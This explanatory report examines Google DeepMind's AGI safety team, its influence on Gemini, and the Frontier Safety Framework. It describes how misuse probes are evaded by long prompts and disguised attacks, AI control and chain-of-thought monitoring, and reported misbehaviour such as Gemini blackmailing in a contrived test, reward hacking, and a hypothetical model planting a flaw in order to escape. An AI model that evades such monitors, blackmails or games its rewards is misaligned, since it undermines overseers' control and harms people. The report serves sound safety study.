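# Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Team: Its Route to Impact and Its Influence Within Google

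## The team and its argument for working inside Google

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) is a research group at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The team studies how such systems could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Its central concern is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the technology the team worries about. The team's members defend working there with a theory of change, an account of how their work would lead to the outcome they want. They argue that they can reduce the danger by changing how Google trains and deploys Gemini, advising the people who decide on releases, and publishing work that other companies can use.

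### People and reporting lines

Rohin Shah and Seb Farquhar lead the team. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe it as Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. A team member told a reader at the time that any headcount between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted as part of the team. The July 2026 summary gives no newer figure.

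In 2024 the team's leaders were Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as executive sponsor. Dragan also ran a wider safety organisation, which included a separate Gemini Safety team that did safety training for current models. She has since changed jobs. Shah told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and produces a podcast, that his manager had gone from head of safety to co-lead of Gemini post-training. Post-training follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data and shapes how it behaves. So the team's manager helps run a process that the team wants to influence, and she also shares responsibility for releasing the product. Shah recorded the interview around the end of 2025, and it came out in June 2026. He stressed that the opinions in it were his own and not Google's.

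ASAT is easy to confuse with the AI Responsibility team, a separate group of about 90 people. DIGITIMES called that group the "AI safety team" in its headline, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists chemical, biological and nuclear threats among the risks the Responsibility team assesses in Gemini. The two groups' subjects overlap, since ASAT also tests models for dangerous capabilities and works with partner teams on Google's risk assessments.

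On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Hassabis still advises him, and works with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". In a memo to staff quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed. He also named the Gemini roadmap as his primary focus and called for "absolute intention and velocity".

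Some staff saw a loss of independence. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three anonymous DeepMind engineers said that power was passing from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They said that the laboratory, without a chief executive of its own, was partly dissolving into the rest of the company. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The engineers were not talking specifically about ASAT, and they spoke at a time of delayed models and anger over defence contracts. But the change does affect the team, because it has historically worked from London and the Gemini training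 it hopes to shape now falls under an executive who reports directly to Pichai.

### The theory of change

The team's main statement of strategy is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), a paper with about 30 authors from Google DeepMind. It grew out of a gap the team had noticed in its own research. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their main research bets did "not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk", and that they were mapping the logical structure of the misalignment problem to cover it better.

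That paper concerns technical work. To get from there to a case for doing the work at Google, one has to join it to Shah's interviews and to the team's periodic summaries. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. Catastrophic misalignment is plausible, though not what one should expect by default. *Stated*, by Shah in his own name.
2. Many of the problems will show themselves early enough for researchers to study them and build defences. *Stated*, by Shah, who rests it partly on the April 2025 paper's assumption that AI progress is roughly continuous.
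3. Today's models resemble the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress in aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over. *Stated*, by the team in July 2026.
4. People inside a company can change what it builds and releases. *Partly stated.* Shah considers company safety teams probably the biggest force in what companies do, technically, to make AI safe. The extension to releases is a reconstruction from his account of the team's advisory role.
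5. Published work changes what other companies do. *Reconstructed* as a general premise. The team claims particular successes, such as helping to bring about a tentative industry consensus on preserving chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

Shah has long held that technical knowledge is not enough. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he said that the managers of AI laboratories must also choose the right alignment methods and know how to apply them in practice. His later description of Gemini explains why he thinks this is hard. Developers have to produce a single set of model weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints at once, from speed to the number of languages it handles, and a change made for safety can damage something apparently unrelated. A company can therefore carry out only a few safety measures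 at a time. If that is right, someone who knows the constraints first-hand has a real advantage over an outsider with an equally good idea.

### Planning ahead, and the case for a pause

The continuity assumption relates progress to inputs such as computing power and research labour, not to calendar time. Shah accepts that AI systems which do AI research could cause an "intelligence explosion", with a great deal of progress in a short time, but he expects each step to remain roughly predictable from its inputs.

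Shah told 80,000 Hours that the team's planning horizon is often "somewhere between three months and five years", depending on the work. Team members try to foresee which problems the coming models will raise and to have defences ready. If the defences are not ready, the options include slowing or pausing development and going to governments. The team does not try to solve the alignment of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before anyone builds it. Shah thought it "sheer hubris" to believe that anyone had even listed all the problems. He gave an esoteric example from anthropics, the study of how to reason from facts about one's own existence, where a perfectly aligned AI might rightly draw different conclusions than a human would from the same evidence. That possibility bears on whether people should delegate such questions to it.

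Shah's median guess was that developers would be able to usefully monitor models' chain of thought for about four more years. The team was already preparing AI control for the period after that, a set of safeguards designed to work even if the model is misaligned.

Shah does not campaign for a pause now because he thinks the main obstacle to a global pause is disagreement about whether AI will take over, and that good scientific evidence would do the most to resolve it. He wants researchers to establish whether each next step of scaling is safe. When he spoke, he thought the next step was safe, but he allowed that a later one might not be. He prefers evidence to advocacy because evidence supports whichever side is right, whereas campaigning can win support for a false claim as easily as for a true one. He said that he and many others with a say would change their minds if, for example, an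 audit inside Google caught a model planting a security flaw so that it could later copy itself out.

This gives the team another reason to work inside Google, since outsiders cannot watch how models behave on Google's own systems. But such evidence helps only if the team gets it before the model can do serious damage, and the team would get it late or never from a model that was good at hiding its aims.

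### From long-range research to the "midgame"

In 2024 the team's largest bets were on amplified oversight (ways for people to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves), mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) and frontier safety, which included testing Gemini for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, however, Shah and Farquhar recalled that in its alignment work the team had preferred conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence. They said it had avoided Gemini's current priorities because these took a lot of effort and "seemed poor analogies for future risks". A team member guessed in 2024 that focusing only on safety practice would slow research progress by around a factor of ten.

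By July 2026 Shah and Farquhar described the team as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on getting its work into production. They gave two reasons for this besides the resemblance between present and future models. First, some features of today's models, such as readable chain of thought, may persist through path dependence, so that early choices affect the alignment of later systems. Second, if timelines are short, near-future Gemini models may drive AI research, and those would be the models that need aligning. In a newer strand of work called Deep Alignment, the team looks for projects likely to generalise to future systems and then works with the Gemini teams to put them into use. Shah said that in hiring, the team increasingly needed people who want to do the obvious thing and see it through, with more weight on software engineering.

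I would not read this as a simple correction of an earlier mistake, because models changed too.

The production focus makes the team's work easier to check, since a safeguard either runs in Gemini or doesn't. It also makes the case for the team depend more on the claim that current models resemble superintelligent ones. In 2024, a sceptic who doubted that current models taught anyone much about superintelligence could still value research aimed directly at superintelligence, but that sceptic has less reason to value improvements to Gemini.

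### How likely is misalignment?

Shah grants that developers could quite easily train a model to be deceptive by accident, but he doubts that this would lead to a takeover. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, developers might score attempts that last a week, or a month at most. He told 80,000 Hours that a model should learn from this to get a high score within that period, if need be by reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring). Seizing power would require ambitions over a much longer span. Shah knows of no argument that rules out short-range deception generalising into long-range ambition, but he does not predict it. He is also not much persuaded by existing demonstrations of scheming. He suspects that in some of them the model is playing an evil AI from science fiction. In others, it deceives its trainers to protect a value that people might want it to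 have, such as refusing harmful requests.

Paul Christiano sounds more alarmed. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, and formerly headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In the 2026 Hinton Lectures, he argued that recent evidence points to AI capabilities improving much faster in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research. 80,000 Hours, which released the lectures as a podcast, said that in them a notably careful thinker "finally sounds the alarm".

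Shah and Christiano disagree about timing. Around the end of 2025, Shah thought that AI systems on a par with human AI researchers might be a decade away. He pointed to a measure his team had built with the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It showed linear progress at the time, and he said that acceleration would be the sign to watch for. His estimate is now a year old, and Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand". Christiano's forecast therefore deserves more weight than Shah's older one. But faster progress would not by itself make a takeover likely. That depends on whether a habit of gaming scores grows into a drive for control, which Shah's argument does not settle.

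A surge in 2027 and 2028 would fall within both the team's planning horizon and the period in which Shah expected chain of thought to stay readable. It would leave much less time to find a problem, study it and get a fix into Gemini. Shah also qualifies the claim that problems will show up early. A model might behave well until it has the power to succeed at doing harm, so safety methods must keep working across a threshold that nobody can safely test. He expects capabilities to grow smoothly, but said a model's disposition to do harm could change sharply from one version to the next, because small changes in post-training can have large effects.

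A different objection concerns the claim that current models resemble later ones. The founder of Resolution, a nonprofit that pursues neglected safety research, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading companies' plans could work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. Shah agrees with much of this. His first worry was systems whose arguments people cannot follow or whose reasoning is too alien to monitor. Current models are not like that, so he considers success in aligning them weak evidence that such systems can be aligned.

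His position is consistent with the July 2026 summary only because the summary makes a narrower claim. Shah and Farquhar expect present methods to carry over to models that can substantially accelerate AI research, but do not say the same of superintelligence. Extending alignment to superintelligence requires those research models to help align their successors. Shah thinks they could, because everyday alignment research looks much like the research that makes models more capable, so an AI that speeds up one should speed up the other. He added that the company has to be willing to devote the computing power to it. Google's executives make that decision, and the team can only advise them.

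## How the team's research reaches Gemini and other companies

The team has many more ideas for making Gemini safer than Google can put into a model at once, because each model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements with one set of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Shah told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his team knows what to do. Carrying it out is harder, because engineers have to check that each change hasn't harmed something else.

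### The apathetic company

Shah thinks people who worry about AI would do better to treat a company as apathetic than as an adversary, which is how Wiblin suggested they mostly see the companies. Shah means that an outsider with a proposal should expect to deal with busy people, who are likely to act on it if the outsider spells out exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else they care about. He doesn't mean that companies are literally apathetic, and pointed out that DeepMind was paying for an AGI safety team well before he joined, though it didn't need to.

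Shah's example of outside research that influenced the team is the work on AI control by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. The team already planned to monitor its models. Redwood added a distinction between trusted models and untrusted ones, which might be working against their developers, and a way to measure the safety and usefulness of a monitoring scheme. Shah told Wiblin that in the medium term Google will probably rely on control-style arguments to show that Gemini is safe from misalignment when staff use it internally.

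The apathy model explains how a company that cares about safety could still fail to carry out sensible proposals, but it is less useful for telling apathy from reluctance. Some of the hundred requirements, such as speed, matter for commercial reasons, and somebody at Google decides how much speed to give up for safety. A busy company with good intentions and a company that cares mainly about profit will both adopt a safety measure that requires little sacrifice. They would behave differently only if the measure required a large sacrifice.

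Filters are among the easier measures to use. A filter checks a model's inputs or outputs from outside the model, so engineers can update it or aim it at one kind of prompt without retraining Gemini. Shah said that Google mostly uses filters to respond to safety problems it finds after release, but that they can't solve everything. For example, a filter might block a request for malicious code, but it doesn't change the model's goals.

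### From interpretability research to a safeguard

The clearest case of the team's research reaching the product is a filter for harmful prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set out to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Training a model to refuse such prompts isn't robust enough on its own. Having a second language model read every prompt works better, but can double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first.

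A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, avoids most of that expense because it reuses computation that Gemini does anyway. As Gemini processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The researchers took the vectors from one layer in the middle of the model. In the simplest design, a linear probe, the probe multiplies each token's vector *x* by a learned vector *w* and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

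score = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*

If the score passes a threshold, the system can step in before Gemini answers.

Averaging fails on long prompts because an attacker can put a short malicious request next to several code repositories, and the harmless text dilutes the signal. The researchers built such prompts, close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, and the linear probe missed 99% of the attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, still missed 88%.

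They then tried scoring a prompt by its most suspicious tokens alone. This design, MultiMax, caught almost every long attack, but it raised too many false alarms because a million harmless tokens are likely to include a few that look suspicious. They selected a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the score.

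| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

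The last column combines nine error rates, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to almost never block an innocent user. By that measure, the selected probe comes close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. But the weighting hides a large difference in security. The probe missed about twice as many adaptive attacks as Gemini did, in which another model had disguised the request inside a story, and about twice as many attacks that built up over several turns of conversation.

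The two classifiers can be combined, with the probe settling the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Flash. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the combined error was lower than that of either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. An alternative, training an attention probe directly on long prompts, gave an error of 2.38% but took 22 times as much compute. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that did about as well as the selected probe.

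According to Kramár and colleagues, these findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. A separate Google group, the Gemini Introspection workstream, worked with them to add the probes to the production system. Shah and Farquhar say that even this change was complex because probes touch many parts of Google's infrastructure. They credit the company's Frontier Safety Framework with getting people to start on such defences well before they were needed.

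So a team that doesn't control the product can get a safeguard into it. The case is weaker evidence of what Google would do if a safeguard were expensive, because the probes take very little compute to run and don't change the model's weights. They also address misuse by people, whereas the team's central concern is misalignment. Google might have come to use probes without the team, since researchers at Anthropic had already published work on low-compute probes in 2025, and Kramár and colleagues built on it. The new designs do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and the experiments covered only what users type, not what Gemini writes back.

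The team has worked with Google's security staff to address misalignment by building monitoring into the AI agents that Google uses internally. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on AI control.

### Where Gemini's behaviour comes from

Deep Alignment, the newer strand of work that aims to change the model itself, has further to go. Its researchers first need to know which part of training produces the behaviour they want to change. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning. For *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the team's interpretability researchers took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash after initial training, applied only Gemini's usual SFT, and compared the results with the released models.

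The two sets of models scored similarly on tests covering ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. They had not expected the models to be so similar, and warned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. The result is relevant to Shah's argument that reinforcement learning is unlikely to give a model long-range ambitions, since it seems to have made little difference to the safety of these models. But most of the tests used single prompts, which would reveal little about aims that extend over months.

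Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* found that deleting the SFT examples that teach a bad behaviour works surprisingly poorly, though it is the obvious remedy if the behaviour comes from SFT. The paper studied three traits of Gemini: expressing distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

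They trained Gemini 3 Flash, starting again from the version without post-training, on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an openly available model. Each run used the same prompts with answers from a different source. The student model picked up both the date confusion and the blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own training data, which other companies' models had written. Distress depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model had answered them.

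The researchers then changed only small groups of prompts. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait. Dropping the prompts entirely had almost no effect, and the researchers could not tell why. The remaining answers may have shown milder signs of the trait that were enough to teach it, or the model may have learned from them a general assistant character that included the trait. In another run, using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts and Olmo's for the rest increased the rate of blackmail.

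These preliminary results give some support to Shah's description of how hard Gemini is to change. A few hundred role-play answers affected whether the model would blackmail someone, which few engineers would have guessed. The results also suggest that a practical method is to get one model to behave well and then have it write the next model's training answers.

Neither study reports a change to a released model. After the first study, the researchers wrote only that they "plan to try to intervene here in the future". Shah and Farquhar also don't name a released model that behaves differently because of Deep Alignment's work.

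### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

The team's published research could also influence other companies. Shah and Farquhar's first highlighted example of influence concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out. They recall that a couple of years ago, the prevailing opinion was that this reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, and is therefore of little use for monitoring.

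The team replied that this mostly happens on easy tasks. A model may be able to answer an easy question without any written reasoning, so the reasoning it writes may play no part in producing the answer. A hard task requires more steps in sequence. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model writes. On a long enough problem, the model must therefore use its chain of thought as working memory. Many of the most worrying forms of misalignment, such as planning a complicated act of sabotage, would need this kind of reasoning, so evidence of them would appear in the text a monitor reads.

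The argument shows that the information must be there, but not that a person could read it. Models do tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from so much human writing, but there is no proof that further training will preserve this habit. The argument also depends on the architecture. A model that could pass its internal state back to itself without turning it into words might do long stretches of hidden reasoning. To measure this, the team has proposed opaque serial depth, which is roughly the number of sequential steps a model can compute without writing anything down. The team has since studied the transparency of DiffusionGemma, a model that generates text by a different process.

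Shah and Farquhar say it is their "impression" that this work moved the field towards treating chain of thought as worth preserving and led to a tentative industry consensus. The first claim is plausible, since the argument is prominent in *Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper that the team wrote with researchers from other organisations. But it is hard to say how much credit the team deserves, because its co-authors were also arguing for the idea and some of their organisations might have reached the same view anyway. Shah and Farquhar do not give an example of a company that changed its plans because of the team's work.

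Companies have also given up little so far by following the consensus on keeping chain of thought readable. Shah gave Wiblin an economic reason to expect reasoning to stay readable: the chips that train these models are fast because they do many calculations in parallel, which favours designs with few hidden steps in sequence. The team's influence would face a harder test if a less transparent design performed better. Shah said he would want an industry-wide standard in that case, because it would be more stable than restraint by one company.

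### What the team publishes and what it keeps

Some of the team's most useful publications may be reports of failure. For a time its interpretability research centred on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. The hope was that each feature would match a concept people can recognise. The team tried them on various practical tasks, got mainly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere, including to probes. Shah and Farquhar believe this change significantly influenced interpretability research outside Google, though that is again the team's own judgement. Publishing such results can save other researchers from repeating the work, but a laboratory has little commercial reason to do it.

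The team still released Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models. Outside researchers can't study Gemini's internals, but these tools let them examine a smaller related model and judge for themselves whether the method deserves more effort. The team has also advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years. That figure measures the team's effort, and its influence would be easier to judge if the team reported which of them other companies had used.

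Shah thinks the team's papers often go unnoticed. Ideas in this field spread largely by word of mouth in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the team is centred in London. He gave the example of MONA, a training method meant to prevent a model from cheating in several steps, such as writing tests that are too easy and then writing bad code that passes them. Under MONA, an overseer rewards each step according to how useful it looks at the time, and rewards from later steps aren't credited to earlier ones, so the model gains nothing by preparing a cheat. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the cheat, but the method also gives up some brilliant moves that the overseer fails to appreciate. Shah thought it plausible that companies would use MONA, but he did not name one that had.

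The best evidence that publication can change a company's behaviour comes from other organisations' research that influenced Google. Redwood's papers shaped how the team thinks about control, and Anthropic's research on probes contributed to a safeguard that now runs in Gemini. If Google's researchers learn from outside work, researchers at other companies probably learn from Google's, though the team has not documented a case as clear as these two.

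Much of the team's work closest to the product is unpublished, including most of its work on mitigations, according to Shah and Farquhar. Its recent experimental work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge, is also unpublished, although it takes up most of the team's effort on amplified oversight. There can be good reasons for secrecy. A detailed description of a filter helps people get around it, and Shah raised the concern that a misaligned model could learn from its training data how developers plan to contain it. But secrecy stops other companies from copying the team's defences and outsiders from judging whether they work.

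Commercial secrecy is harder to defend on safety grounds. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The team has continued to publish since then, including results unfavorable to Google, such as Gemini's tendency to blackmail in a test and the share of disguised attacks that its probes miss. But the published papers don't show how many others Google delayed or stopped.

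## Who decides whether a Google model is released

The team also tries to reduce risk by advising the people who decide when a model is ready. Wiblin asked Shah the question his audience had submitted most often: could the team veto the training or release of a future AGI? Shah answered that its role is advisory. If Pichai disagreed with its recommendation, his decision would prevail.

### Advice, escalation and veto

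Shah said that when he thinks something is wrong with a model, he takes the concern to Dragan, his manager. If she agrees, she passes it up a level and recommends that Google not launch. He also objected to the question for treating the team as an adversary that needs hard power over the company. He thinks that would be an unhealthy way to run a company, and sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

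This is stronger than a right to offer opinions, because a senior person has to consider the concern. But each step depends on the more senior person's judgement. Dragan could decide that Shah was wrong, and he described no way to bypass her. As co-lead of Gemini post-training, she is hard for other executives to ignore, but she also has a stake in finishing the model on time.

A veto would matter most when the team and the executives saw the same evidence and disagreed. Shah's approach works well if bad launches usually happen because executives lack information, but badly if executives understand the risk and accept more of it than the team would. Google is not publicly known to have cancelled a launch on the team's advice. This is weak evidence against the team's influence, since a successful warning might lead only to an unannounced delay.

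For some everyday harms, a bad test result is almost enough to block a release. Before any launch, Google checks whether the model will help write a suicide note or incite violence, and Shah said that if the numbers are bad enough, "we won't launch that model". Researchers can measure those harms directly by giving the model prompts and reading its answers, but they have to use indirect evidence to judge whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, which leaves executives more room to disagree.

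### Two internal councils

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) described two bodies that review this kind of risk. The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules for developing AI. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility. The AGI Safety Council (ASC), led by Legg, analyses AGI risk and recommends safety measures. Dragan and colleagues did not list the councils' other members or say whether either council could block a release. Neither council appears to publish its decisions.

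That description dates from April 2025, well before Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Google's current rules for severe risks, from April 2026, don't name either council. They require approval from "the appropriate governance function", without identifying it. So it is unclear whether the councils still exist in the same form, or whether either approves releases.

A researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, criticised this gap in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The researcher thought the new rules were an improvement overall, but objected that they don't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. These omissions matter a great deal to the AGI safety team because its power consists of escalating disagreements.

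### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or FSF, sets out the company's rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. The FSF is built around critical capability levels (CCLs). Researchers define each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A CCL describes the danger without safeguards, so Google may still release a model that reaches one if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

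| Area | What a model at the critical level does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially and systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding to expected severe harm | 2+ |
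| Accelerating AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | 4 |

The security levels describe how well a model's weights are protected from theft or tampering, and follow a scale developed by RAND, a research institute. Google added level 2+, which has extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

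Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google assesses how close the model is to each CCL, mainly through early-warning evaluations that test for specific dangerous abilities. Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL. This safety margin is meant to ensure that a model doesn't become dangerous between two rounds of testing. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the model only if that version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for release.

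When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff investigate how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. Usually they add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or verifying who its users are. They may instead adjust the alert threshold if they judge that the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable.

Staff next estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. For a model at a CCL, they must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards reduce the severe risk to an acceptable level. The unnamed governance function then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

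This decision leaves a lot to judgement. When assessing misuse, for example, Google may consider what people can already do with other companies' models. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's model probably adds little danger. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company did this, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. The security levels are flexible too, since Google may decide that weaker protection is adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

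The FSF also restricts the use of a model more than its development. Google must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a model outside the company. For the dangers of AI research and misalignment, the rule also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research. Neither rule stops Google from developing the model further, although the FSF separately requires adequate security for its weights. So the team can't use the FSF's deployment rules to argue that Google must stop training a dangerous model that lacks safeguards against misalignment.

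By definition, a model reaches the acceleration level only once AI progress has already sped up, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold. The FSF lets Google use both tests and information about its own research progress, which makes sense because Google can observe its researchers directly. But outsiders can't check that information without access to the company.

### From misuse to loss of control

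Google published the first FSF in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The second version, published in February 2025, added deceptive alignment to the risks it covers, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. In deceptive alignment, a model hides aims that conflict with those of its developers. Redwood and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, advised on the misalignment section.

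*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of the FSF in September 2025. This version added the CCL for harmful manipulation and extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. The second change brought the FSF closer to the team's main concern, since Shah thinks a misaligned model could more easily cause problems inside Google, where it has more permissions.

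Version 3.1, published in April 2026 and still the latest, introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs) for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. A model reaches the second level if Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

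Reaching the stealth TCL triggers periodic assessments of misalignment risk, including the risk from internal use. If Google finds the internal risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. The GovAI researcher called the stealth TCL arguably the most important one to get right, but found its definition vague and could not tell which tests would determine whether a model had reached it.

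### Whether to test before every launch

Shah thinks that requiring tests for dangerous capabilities before a launch is a poor strategy. A company wants to release a finished model as soon as possible, so if the launch has to wait for the tests, the people who design them come under pressure to make them quick. Shah said his team can push back and ask for more time, but "it's not an infinite amount".

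He also thinks such a requirement adds little safety, because capabilities improve fairly smoothly. If a model tested a month ago was below the danger level by more than a month's likely progress, Google can release the next version without repeating every test. Testing before an outside release also gives little protection against a misaligned model that Google's own staff are already using.

Shah makes an exception for tests of what a model is inclined to do, rather than what it can do. Because a model's inclinations can change sharply between versions, he thinks Google needs to test each model before releasing it if the argument that the model is safe depends on it not being malicious.

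An objection to this is that outsiders most need assurance at launch, when many more people get access to the model at once, including some who want to misuse it. Outsiders also can't see whether Google ran a good test last month or left a large enough margin. Because a launch is public, outsiders know when to expect results under a rule tied to it, which makes that rule much easier to check than a promise to test regularly.

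The size of the margin also depends on the speed of progress. If AI systems make research several times faster, capabilities will change much more in the month after a test. Under the FSF, Google can respond by testing more often or adjusting its thresholds, but it has to notice the acceleration in time.

I think Shah is right that rushed tests are bad, but that doesn't remove the need for public accountability. A company could run slow, thorough tests on a regular schedule and still publish the latest results with each launch and explain how the released model differs from the one it tested.

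### What happened with Gemini 3 Pro

Google did something like this with its previous generation of models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff ran the full set of weapons tests on a similar earlier version of the model. They judged that the final version was not materially more capable and ran only limited extra tests on it. The outside testers had also examined an earlier version. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the CCLs and was acceptable to release.

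The cybersecurity results show how hard it can be to measure the remaining safety margin. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results crossed the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's had, but Google judged that the model was still below the CCL. The older set had become too easy to track much further progress, and the zero on the newer set doesn't show how close the model was to solving any of the challenges.

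Google's handling of biological and chemical weapons is more open to criticism. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CCL, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Google then revised the FSF, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on a laboratory biology benchmark, with a notable gain on cloning questions, and did not differ significantly on a virology benchmark.

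Google DeepMind's stated reason for this is that the revised FSF is better calibrated to real-world harm. A model may answer exam questions well without giving an amateur much practical help in a laboratory. In expert tests, Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time, and its answers lacked important detail. So the new standard may well be better than the old one, and the company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. But the company that wanted to release the model also decided how to measure its danger. Readers can check the published scores but not how the company used them to reach its decision.

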